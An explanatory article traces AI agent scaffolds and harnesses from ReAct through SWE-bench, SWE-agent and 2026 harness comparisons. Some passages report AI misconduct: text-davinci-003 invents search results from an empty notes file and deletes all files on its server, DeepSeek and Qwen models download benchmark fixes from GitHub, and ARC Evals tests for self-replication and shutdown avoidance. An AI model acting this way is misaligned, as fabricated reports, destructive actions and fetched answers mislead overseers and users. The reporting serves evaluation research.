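# From scaffolds to harnesses: SWE-agent, agent-computer interfaces and trained computer-use agents

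## What "scaffold" and "harness" meant before SWE-agent

A large language model is a trained neural network that takes in text (and, in newer models, images) and produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but another program has to run the command. An AI agent combines a model with such a program, which is ordinary code that sends the model a prompt, extracts a command from the reply, runs it and sends back the result, repeating until the task ends. In 2023 and 2024, developers mostly called this surrounding code a scaffold. Many now call it a harness. Today's agents for writing software or operating a computer still have this structure. Their success depends on both the model and the code around it, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

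SWE-agent, a coding agent that Princeton researchers released in 2024, made the design of the code around the model a research subject in its own right. The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are older than SWE-agent, and so is SWE-bench, the benchmark the researchers tested it on.

### The loop

Before programs did this job, people sometimes did it by hand. Willison (2022), in *You are GPT-3*, described a prompt by Riley Goodside that let OpenAI's GPT-3 answer questions with accurate arithmetic and facts from Wikipedia. GPT-3 wrote a line of Python, and the user ran it in IPython, an interactive Python console, and pasted the output back into the prompt for GPT-3 to continue. IPython labels its outputs "Out[", so Goodside made that string a stop sequence, which halted generation as soon as GPT-3 produced it. Otherwise GPT-3 would have gone on to invent a plausible output.

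Put code in the user's place and the result is an agent. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop a form that later agents widely copied:

1. The code assembles a prompt from the task and a few worked examples.
2. The model outputs a "thought" in plain language and then a proposed action.
3. The code recognises the action and executes it.
4. The code adds the result, which Yao and colleagues call an observation, to the end of the transcript.
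5. The longer transcript becomes the next prompt.

In ReAct's notation, the model at step *t* chooses an action *a*ₜ given the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the history of observations and actions so far. ReAct adds any piece of language to the set of possible actions. Such an action, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and so affects what the model writes next.

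The model had three commands for answering questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles. *Search* returned the first five sentences of an article, or a list of similar titles if the article didn't exist. *Lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given string, like the find function in a browser. *Finish* submitted an answer. The model was Google's PaLM-540B, and Yao and colleagues did not change its weights in these tests. Everything else was scaffold: the worked examples, the three commands, the code that fetched the sentences, the growing transcript, and the limit of seven steps. One version of the system switched to another method after reaching that limit.

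The loop did not always improve the answers. On HotpotQA, a set of such multi-article questions, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right, against 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in text but cannot look anything up. On the fact-checking set Fever, ReAct scored higher, 60.9% to 56.3%. Yao and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of HotpotQA runs and attributed 56% of the chain-of-thought failures to invented facts or reasoning, and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Yao and colleagues had deliberately kept the search command much weaker than the best retrieval systems, so the scaffold, not the model, probably caused some of those failures.

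ReAct's largest gain came on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, where it beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed performance on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the test problems, rather than to the mixing of thought and action. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the results. If the critique is right, whoever wrote the prompt had supplied a good part of the solution. The objection applies to the claims about thoughts, not to the simpler cycle of acting and observing.

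### Early uses of "scaffold"

Nobody seems to know who first called this code a scaffold. AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding*, an explainer for newcomers, calls it a "fuzzy term" of unclear origin and gives one early example, a Google paper from March 2022 that used the word differently. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a visual editor in which designers could link several model calls into a chain, with each step's output feeding the next. The paper says the editor "provides scaffolds", but these were aids for the human designer, such as help with understanding what the model could do and with finding errors. It used "chain" for the code linking the model calls, which later writers would call a scaffold.

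A clear use of "scaffolding" in the later sense comes from early 2023, when Beth Barnes's team was testing whether models were dangerous. The team, ARC Evals, was part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and is now the independent organisation METR. It wanted to know whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid shutdown. In a conference talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) explained that testing this took a small amount of code, a "scaffolding program that sort of turns the model into an agent". The team also used the word in the prompt, telling the model that its text came from "a scaffolding program running on a cloud computing server". The model had three commands. One ran code in the server's shell, one started a new copy of the model on a subtask, and one did nothing, which left room to reason in text.

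Barnes gave an example in which text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, was asked to improve the scaffold's own code by adding a reminder of how much context the model had left. The first copy of the model sensibly delegated the search for code that already dealt with this. The second copy searched the file, saved the results to a notes file and opened it. The notes file was blank, but the model reported matches and wrote a summary of them, which went back to the first copy as fact. Goodside's stop sequence guarded against the same failure, except that here the model made up matches even though the scaffold had returned the true (empty) output. At other times text-davinci-003 deleted all the files on the server, including its own program.

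The same team tested GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes their program as "a simple read-execute-print loop" that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. The versions they tried, which were not fine-tuned for the task, were ineffective at replicating autonomously. In METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023), Barnes added that models given only the ability to write and run code had some success at parts of the problem, such as browsing the internet and getting people to do things for them.

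That description had an effect its writers did not want. Toran Bruce Richards, who created Auto-GPT, told the team that reading it had inspired him, according to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*. Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in a simple loop, prompting it to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. ARC Evals thought something similar would have appeared soon anyway, noting that LangChain, a toolkit for chaining model calls, had come earlier and independently. Still, *Managing risks of our own work* says that when the team published a fuller report on its agents, it withheld the complete transcripts of runs "using our scaffolding", which suggests it did not consider them trivial.

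Auto-GPT was a craze by April 2023. On 11 April, *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (Millidge, 2023) defined scaffolded systems as those that "wrap a programmatic scaffold around an LLM core" and chain many model calls to complete a task too big for one prompt. Millidge preferred "scaffolded" to the rival term "agentized" because not every such program needs to be an agent. For example, a program that summarises a book chapter by chapter and then summarises the summaries is also scaffolded. The essay *Scaffolded LLMs* later adopted this definition, widened it to include systems with several different models, and criticised the "evolving, and often conflicting, terminology".

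Builders take scaffolding down when the building is done, so the word implies temporary support for a model that cannot yet manage alone. This fits ARC Evals' practice. Barnes described fixing a model's mistakes by hand to see whether it then finished the task or ran into five new kinds of failure, as a way of measuring how far the model was from managing alone.

Millidge, by contrast, compares the model to a computer's processor, the prompt to its working memory, and the scaffold to the program. Faster processors have not made programs unnecessary, which suggests that better models won't make scaffolds unnecessary either. But Millidge also observed that much of the code in scaffolds consisted of prompts and failsafes written around the quirks of a particular model, and expected this to matter less as models became more reliable. I think both views are partly right, but about different parts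 of the code.

Developers can remove a failsafe against invented output once a model stops producing it, but they still need the code that runs the commands, because even a very good model can't run anything by itself.

### Two older harnesses

"Harness" already had two settled meanings in computing when people began to apply it to agents, and both are still in use. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word from medieval armour and horse tack to software testing. A test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions, so that a programmer can check whether it works correctly.

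Machine-learning researchers adopted the term for evaluation harnesses, which run a model through standard tasks and score the results. The best-known is the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, which tests different models on many question sets in the same way so that their scores are comparable.

In the newer sense, an agent harness is roughly what Barnes called a scaffolding program. De Macedo distinguishes it from an evaluation harness, which measures the work after the agent harness has acted. A coding benchmark uses both, and both run commands in a copy of the same project. A report that "the harness" broke could therefore mean that the agent lost its tools or that the grader failed to run the tests.

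### SWE-bench

In October 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago released *SWE-bench*, the benchmark that made this matter. Earlier coding tests mostly asked for a short, self-contained function, but *SWE-bench* used real maintenance work. On the code-hosting site GitHub, users report bugs and request features in "issues", and programmers propose changes in "pull requests". The team collected some 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests.

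About 11,400 candidates remained. They ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions that the fix itself had introduced, since nobody could guess those names from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, more than a third of them from the web framework Django.

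The system under test gets the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. It does not get the human fix or the tests that came with it. Issues average 195 words and projects 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changes about 33. The system answers with a patch, a file that specifies which lines to remove and add.

To grade a patch, the evaluation harness restores the old version of the project, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The tests come from two lists. Those on the first failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Those on the second passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

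One of their examples shows how strict this is. An issue in Sphinx, a documentation generator, concerned a section that was badly formatted when a certain setting was on. A model changed the right function, but wrote the change as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off failed, so the task counted as unresolved.

Strict grading is fair only if the tests are fair, and these tests were written before anyone planned to use them as a benchmark. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests and vague issue descriptions among the flaws that led to SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench from 2024.

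In the first baseline, the model wrote a patch in a single attempt, with no loop. A 438,000-line project would not fit in a prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, to pick files that seemed relevant to the issue. The model received the instructions, the issue, those files and an example patch. Claude 2, the best model in the original study, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. GPT-4-turbo resolved 1.31%, and Claude 3 Opus, which they added in a later revision, resolved 3.79%.

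Some of this was due to BM25, the method that picked the files. With room for 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, in almost half the tasks it missed every file that the human fix had changed. So Jimenez and colleagues also tried giving the models exactly the files that the human had edited, and then the same files with most of the irrelevant code collapsed.

| Model | Files chosen by BM25 | Files the human edited | Same files, mostly folded |
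|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 5.93% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.52% | 1.09% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | not reported | 9.39% |

Claude 2 did better when it was given the right files, but it still failed on about 19 tasks in 20. When the limit on retrieved code rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, BM25 found more of the right files, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

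Only 43% of Claude 2's patches in the BM25 setting could be applied to the code, even after an automatic repair step, so the rest were never tested. Unlike a programmer, the model did not see an error message when a patch failed to apply and could not try again. It also could not open another file or run the code it had changed. Jimenez and colleagues meant the baseline as the simplest possible starting point and encouraged others to try agents and tools on the same tasks.

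## SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface, 2024

SWE-agent gave the model the loop and tools that the first SWE-bench baseline lacked. Six of SWE-bench's seven authors worked on it, including Shunyu Yao, the lead author of *ReAct*. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation and did not change the model's weights. They wanted to know how much the design of the commands and of the computer's replies affects how many bugs an agent can fix.

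### A new kind of user

Programmers usually fix bugs in editors such as VSCode, which check syntax and help them navigate large projects, rather than from a bare command line. Yang and colleagues argue that a language model is a new kind of software user, with its own abilities and limitations, and that it also needs an interface designed for it.

The SWE-agent paper describes two differences between models and people. A person can skim past irrelevant text, while a model has to process everything it receives, which costs money and can make its output worse. The models of early 2024 also could not interpret images well enough to directly operate graphical programs, including the editors that programmers use.

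The Linux shell works entirely in text, but it is still awkward for models. Many of its commands have dozens of options, and no command offers a simple way to change several lines in the middle of a file. Editing commands often print nothing when they succeed, so the model has to run another command to find out what happened.

Yang and colleagues call the layer between the model and the computer an agent-computer interface (ACI). It includes the commands the model may give, the format of the results, and the code that keeps the history and uses it to build each new prompt. The ACI makes up most of a scaffold, and the rest is the loop, the isolated container where the commands run, and a spending limit. Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, part of the project's documentation, compares designing an ACI to writing a good prompt.

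The team designed its own ACI largely by reading transcripts of runs on practice tasks, finding where the model got stuck and changing the interface to help. They drew four principles from this work:

1. Actions should be simple. A model can use a command with few options and short documentation without much need for examples or extra training.
2. Actions should be compact. One command should carry out a whole operation, such as replacing a block of lines, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong.
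3. Feedback should be informative but concise. After an edit, for example, the model needs to see the revised lines but not the entire file.
4. Guardrails should catch common mistakes early, before the model builds on them.

### The commands and replies

SWE-agent runs on top of the Linux shell, so the model can still use ordinary shell commands, except for interactive programs such as the editor vim. It adds about ten commands of its own.

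Three of them are for searching. One finds files by name, one finds a string in a single file, and one finds a string anywhere in a folder and lists the files with the number of matches in each. If a search has more than 50 results, SWE-agent returns none of them and requests a narrower query. For example, when GPT-4 Turbo searched the algebra library SymPy for "Derivative", the output showed only that the word occurred in more than 182 files.

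The model reads files in a viewer that shows 100 lines at a time. The viewer also displays the file's path, its total length and the number of lines out of view above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a given line. With ordinary shell commands, it would have to print the whole file, most of which is usually irrelevant, or calculate which line numbers to request next. Yang and colleagues tried to remove the need for this kind of arithmetic wherever they could.

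The edit command replaces a range of lines, given by its first and last line numbers, with new text. The viewer numbers every line, so the model can copy the numbers it needs. After each edit, SWE-agent runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it. The linter looks for a short list of faults, including broken syntax, bad indentation and names used but never defined. If it finds one, SWE-agent undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the edited code and the code before the edit.

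If that message left out the error, the model might misdiagnose its mistake. The model repeated the same command more often when it wasn't shown the proposed code. Without the original code, it had to rely on a copy from several turns earlier, and sometimes based its next edit on its own rejected version.

SWE-agent also shortens the history by keeping only the last five observations in full. It replaces each older one with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)", but keeps the model's earlier thoughts and commands. When a command prints nothing, SWE-agent tells the model that the command ran successfully. When the model's reply is in the wrong format, SWE-agent asks for another and ends the run after three bad replies in a row.

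The prompt contains the documentation for the commands, a demonstration (the transcript of a successful run on a practice task), the issue, and some tips. The team based the tips on failures it had seen. One is to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it. Another is that a command that failed once will fail again unless the model changes it.

### A rejected edit

One of the paper's example runs shows the linter in use. On Django's administration pages, the label beside a user's password had an HTML attribute meant to point to an input box. This part of the page only displays text, so the attribute had nothing to point to, and the issue was a request to remove it.

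GPT-4 Turbo first looked for a file named after the password widget and found none. It then searched the project for the widget's name, and SWE-agent listed five files, with nine matches in total. After looking through one that did not help, the model opened `forms.py` and received the first 100 of its 440 lines. The password field was defined on lines 54 to 60. A few steps later, the model sent an edit that replaced those seven lines and gave the field its own method for producing a label. The new code called two Django functions, `format_html` and `format_html_join`, which the file had not imported.

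SWE-agent discarded the edit. The model received a message listing the two undefined names, followed by the code with its change and the code without it. The message ended by stating that the change had not gone through and warning against sending the same command again. (The message called these syntax errors. Strictly speaking, Python would have loaded the file and failed only when it ran the new method.)

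In its next thought, the model wrote that it needed to import the functions. It sent the edit again with an import line at the top and a simpler method below. This time the linter found no errors, so the viewer showed the updated file with a reminder to check the indentation and look for duplicate lines.

The guardrail worked, but the fix was still wrong. A linter can find an undefined name but can't check whether a change fixes the bug. The model submitted the fix without testing it, saying it could not run a Django server there. The correct solution was to override a different piece of code, belonging to the widget rather than the field.

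The guardrail also has a drawback, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If the model starts removing an argument from a long function by editing the function's first line, every later use of the argument becomes an undefined name and SWE-agent rejects the edit. The model has to remove those uses first, even if it would naturally work in the other order.

### Results

SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks (12.47%) with GPT-4 Turbo and 10.46% with Claude 3 Opus. The best earlier result was 3.79%, by Claude 3 Opus with the retrieval baseline. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent cost an average of $1.59 per solved task, compared with $0.13 for the retrieval baseline.

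That comparison does not isolate the effect of the interface, because the retrieval baseline had no loop. So Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo a loop and a plain Linux shell, and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes.

| GPT-4 Turbo on Lite | With a demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 11.0% | 7.33% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 16.3% |

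The paper's introduction puts SWE-agent's advantage over the shell at 10.7 percentage points, but this compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell agent without one. The gap is 7 points when both have a demonstration and 9 when neither does. I think 7 is the fairest figure because it compares each agent at its best. The demonstration also helped the shell agent more (3.7 points against 1.7), which fits the claim that simple commands reduce the need for examples.

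GPT-4 Turbo had resolved 2.67% of Lite with retrieval alone. Giving it a shell and a demonstration added about 8 percentage points, and the new interface added another 7, so much of SWE-agent's improvement over the retrieval baseline came from letting the model act and see the results.

### Which parts mattered

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time, again with GPT-4 Turbo on Lite.

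| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| Full history, with no old output hidden | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

A difference of 3 points on 300 tasks is only nine tasks, but it is probably more than chance variation between runs, since six runs of the full interface all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. The runs did not solve the same tasks each time, and together they solved 32.7% of Lite.

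The edit command mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell, even though it still had the special viewer, the search commands and the shortened history. The parts seem to depend on each other, so their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate contributions.

The search experiment is the best evidence for the argument that language models are a new kind of user. The one-by-one search tool steps through matches as Vim and VSCode do, a design made for people. A person would stop at the right match, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through all of them, which could use up its budget or its context. It did worse with this tool than with no search tool.

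### How the runs failed

The linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of the runs on the full benchmark. When the model attempted an edit, it eventually got one accepted 90.5% of the time, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. The model therefore often failed to recover even with a precise error message. The rejection itself may not have caused the drop, because difficult edits are the most likely to fail both the first time and the second.

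Yang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to sort 248 unsuccessful Lite runs by cause. Its labels matched their own on 87% of a sample of 15. In 52.0% of the failures, the agent had written a fix that was wrong or too narrow. In another 23.4%, it had got stuck in a series of failed edits. A better editor might help with the failed edits, but I doubt it would do much for the wrong or narrow fixes.

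Giving the agent more time probably wouldn't have helped much either. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. In the SymPy run with too many search results, GPT-4 Turbo eventually found the right class in a file of 3,389 lines. It then scrolled down 21 times, writing nearly the same thought each time, until it reached the $4 limit.

Some of the successes were also doubtful. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed all the tests. In 32.67% of them, the issue or its comments contained the solution. In another 31.08%, the tests were too weak to catch a patch that was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place. Without these cases, the score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% on the full benchmark and from 18.0% to 9.33% on Lite.

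*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the audit covered one pairing of agent and model. The audit is a good reason to distrust 12.47% as a measure of how many bugs SWE-agent could fix. It gives less reason to doubt the 7-point gap, since the shell agent was tested with the same leaked solutions and weak tests, and the audit did not include its patches.

### Other models and later evidence

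The comparisons above all used the same weights, so the differences must come from the interface. This is strong evidence that the interface mattered a great deal for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for other models is weaker. Claude 3 Opus scored 13.0% on Lite with SWE-agent and 4.33% with retrieval, but Yang and colleagues did not test it with a plain shell, so its gain could have come mostly from the loop rather than the interface.

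The team also chose some settings by testing them on 37 practice tasks. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, 15.1%, with a 100-line viewer and a shortened history, and only 8.7% in one configuration with 200 lines and the full history. Claude 3 Opus scored 8.1% in both configurations. These numbers are rough because there were so few tasks, but they suggest that the best interface may differ between models.

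Much of the design also responds to particular model weaknesses, such as poor arithmetic with line numbers and careless indentation, so a model without them should benefit less. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) later provided some evidence by testing newer models on JavaScript projects whose issues or tests included images. The original SWE-agent interface transferred well, resolving 12.0% of tasks with GPT-4o and 12.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 6.2% for the best competing system. But adding a JavaScript linter did not help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.0% with it, and GPT-4o fell to 9.2%. The newer models may have needed the linter less, or it may have been less useful in JavaScript.

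Hiding old output is still useful, mainly for saving money. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested it again inside SWE-agent and found that in most cases it cut the cost per task by more than half without significantly reducing the number of tasks solved. Having a model summarize the old output instead was not consistently better.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and calls agent-computer interfaces transitional. It argues that developers should redesign software for machines to use, so that agents no longer need a layer adapting them to programs made for people. That may be sensible for new software, but SWE-agent had to work on existing projects.

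The limits on operating graphical programs were also specific to the models of the time. By September 2026, the benchmark *CUA-SWE* (2026) was testing agents on tasks that require both writing code and operating a computer.

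## Separating the model from the scaffold, 2024 to 2026

SWE-agent's experiments kept the model fixed and varied the scaffold. Most people who looked at SWE-bench scores instead wanted to measure the model independently of the code around it. The public leaderboard could not show this, because each team submitted its own combination of model and scaffold.

### SWE-bench Verified and Agentless

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one measure of how well a model could act on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with a later one, CodeR. An evaluator who had tried only the first would have seen less than a tenth of what GPT-4 could do on these tasks. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments must allow for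 improvements that outsiders might make to a model, and that developers should keep repeating their tests, even after training ends.

The tasks also distorted the scores. OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests, with three people reviewing each task. It excluded any task that drew a serious objection from even one reviewer, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified.

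That scaffold was Agentless, the best of the open-source ones OpenAI tried. Xia, Deng and colleagues released it in July 2024. Its code follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose its own actions. It first shows the model a list of the project's files and asks which ones probably need changing. Next it shows an outline of those files and asks for the relevant classes and functions, then for the places to edit. The model writes many candidate patches for those places. The code discards patches that break the project's existing tests and submits the most common remaining patch.

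Agentless is a fixed pipeline in which the model never decides what to do next, so it is not strictly an agent, but it still beat the agents of the time. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that GPT-4o scored 23% on Verified with SWE-agent, ten points below Agentless. A fixed pipeline can't use up its whole budget scrolling through one file, as GPT-4 Turbo had done in SWE-agent.

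### Simpler scaffolds

In late 2024, Anthropic used a scaffold with its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that aimed to give the model "as much control as possible". The model had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files, and a prompt that suggested a general approach. It chose its own steps until it decided it was finished or ran out of context.

The scaffold was small, but Anthropic had designed the tools carefully. To edit a file, the model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again. The tool also requires full file paths, because models made mistakes with relative paths after changing folders. SWE-agent had the same kinds of guardrails, and Anthropic built its code on SWE-agent's framework.

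Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, against a previous best of 45%. This showed that a strong model no longer needed a fixed pipeline to get a leading score. The simple scaffold was not necessarily better than the older ones, since the model was also new.

In July 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model a bash shell but no special viewer, search commands, edit command or linter, and it keeps the full history. With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent resolved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified, when more elaborate agents resolved about 70%. A year earlier, GPT-4 Turbo with a plain shell had scored only about three-fifths of what it scored with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite.

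Better models, probably trained for this kind of work, seem to explain most of the change. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in SWE-agent with tools. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between mini-SWE-agent and Google's own scaffold is only 2 points (74.2% and 76.2%). Different teams produced these scores, so the comparison is rough.

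The SWE-bench leaderboard now has a "bash-only" setting, in which the maintainers run every model in mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration, which they don't tune to raise scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* similarly uses a command-line scaffold called Terminus-2 for every model.

Changes to even a scaffold this small can affect results. mini-SWE-agent's 1.x releases extract commands from the model's ordinary text, while 2.x receives them through tool calling, a structured format built into the model's interface. The 1.x runs also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero where possible, while the 2.x runs leave it unset. SWE-bench therefore warns that results from the two series may not be comparable. A newer model's lead over an older one could come partly from the new format.

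### Why OpenAI stopped reporting Verified

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company would stop reporting Verified scores.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks still number about 82, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025.

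Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, and all three reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a code comment from one fix word for word. This distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons between scaffolds, since a model has the same memorised fixes in every scaffold.

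OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but by July it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks.

### Same model, different scaffold

Several 2026 studies ran the same model in different scaffolds on the same tasks, and most found small differences in the share of tasks solved.

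Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. (The paper's own counts of solved tasks, 17 for Goose and 22 for OpenCode, would make the gap 10 points.)

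Companies often tune a harness to their own models. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether those pairings do better, using 80 private tasks that the models could not have memorised, with two runs of each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The intervals for the difference are wide, from 10.0 points worse to 7.5 better for Anthropic's harness and from 4.4 worse to 6.9 better for OpenAI's, so the study found no clear advantage but did not rule out a moderate one.

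The small average difference for Opus 4.8 may combine two larger, opposite effects. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from real projects and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, so this difference between task types needs to be tested again.

Dan and colleagues used many more tasks, running three models once on each of the 642 in their repaired benchmark.

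| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. The first two figures are low partly because the scores are close to 100%, which leaves few failures for a better scaffold or model to prevent. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. But GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, so easy tasks alone don't explain its consistency across scaffolds.

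None of these studies settles whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used tasks from Verified and cut off internet access because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts in early runs.

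On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run unchanged altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its editing tools and, separately, without its shell. Both times, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on the 45 hardest. In 2024, removing SWE-agent's edit command had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than 7 points.

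### Differences in cost

Scaffolds can differ much more in token use than in score. Vats and Golev report that Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, a 40-fold difference that also appeared with MiniMax.

Goose's number looks too low, however, because it averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for the growing transcript. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain part of the gap.

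The first version of Arjmandi's paper counted stored text twice for deepagents, which greatly inflated its reported cost. After the correction, deepagents cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task as OpenAI's harness and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's. Because some usage records are missing, it is uncertain whether deepagents actually cost more than Anthropic's harness.

Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its token count and list prices. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a shorter prompt doesn't guarantee a lower cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three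 harnesses.

### Where the scaffold still matters

In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, headed one section "Scaffolds matter as much as models". They estimated that a good scaffold could raise scores by up to 20%, though the gap was larger in one of their examples. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Some models often failed to call Epoch's tools, which ended the run. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, an upgrade to the group's setup in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch changed the scaffold, task environments and token limits together, so the scaffold's share of the gain is unknown.

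Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, separated some of these factors. They built one harness and varied its parts across 176 combinations of settings, models and benchmarks. In one test they replaced its file and search tools with bash alone.

| Model | Verified, all tools | Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
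|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

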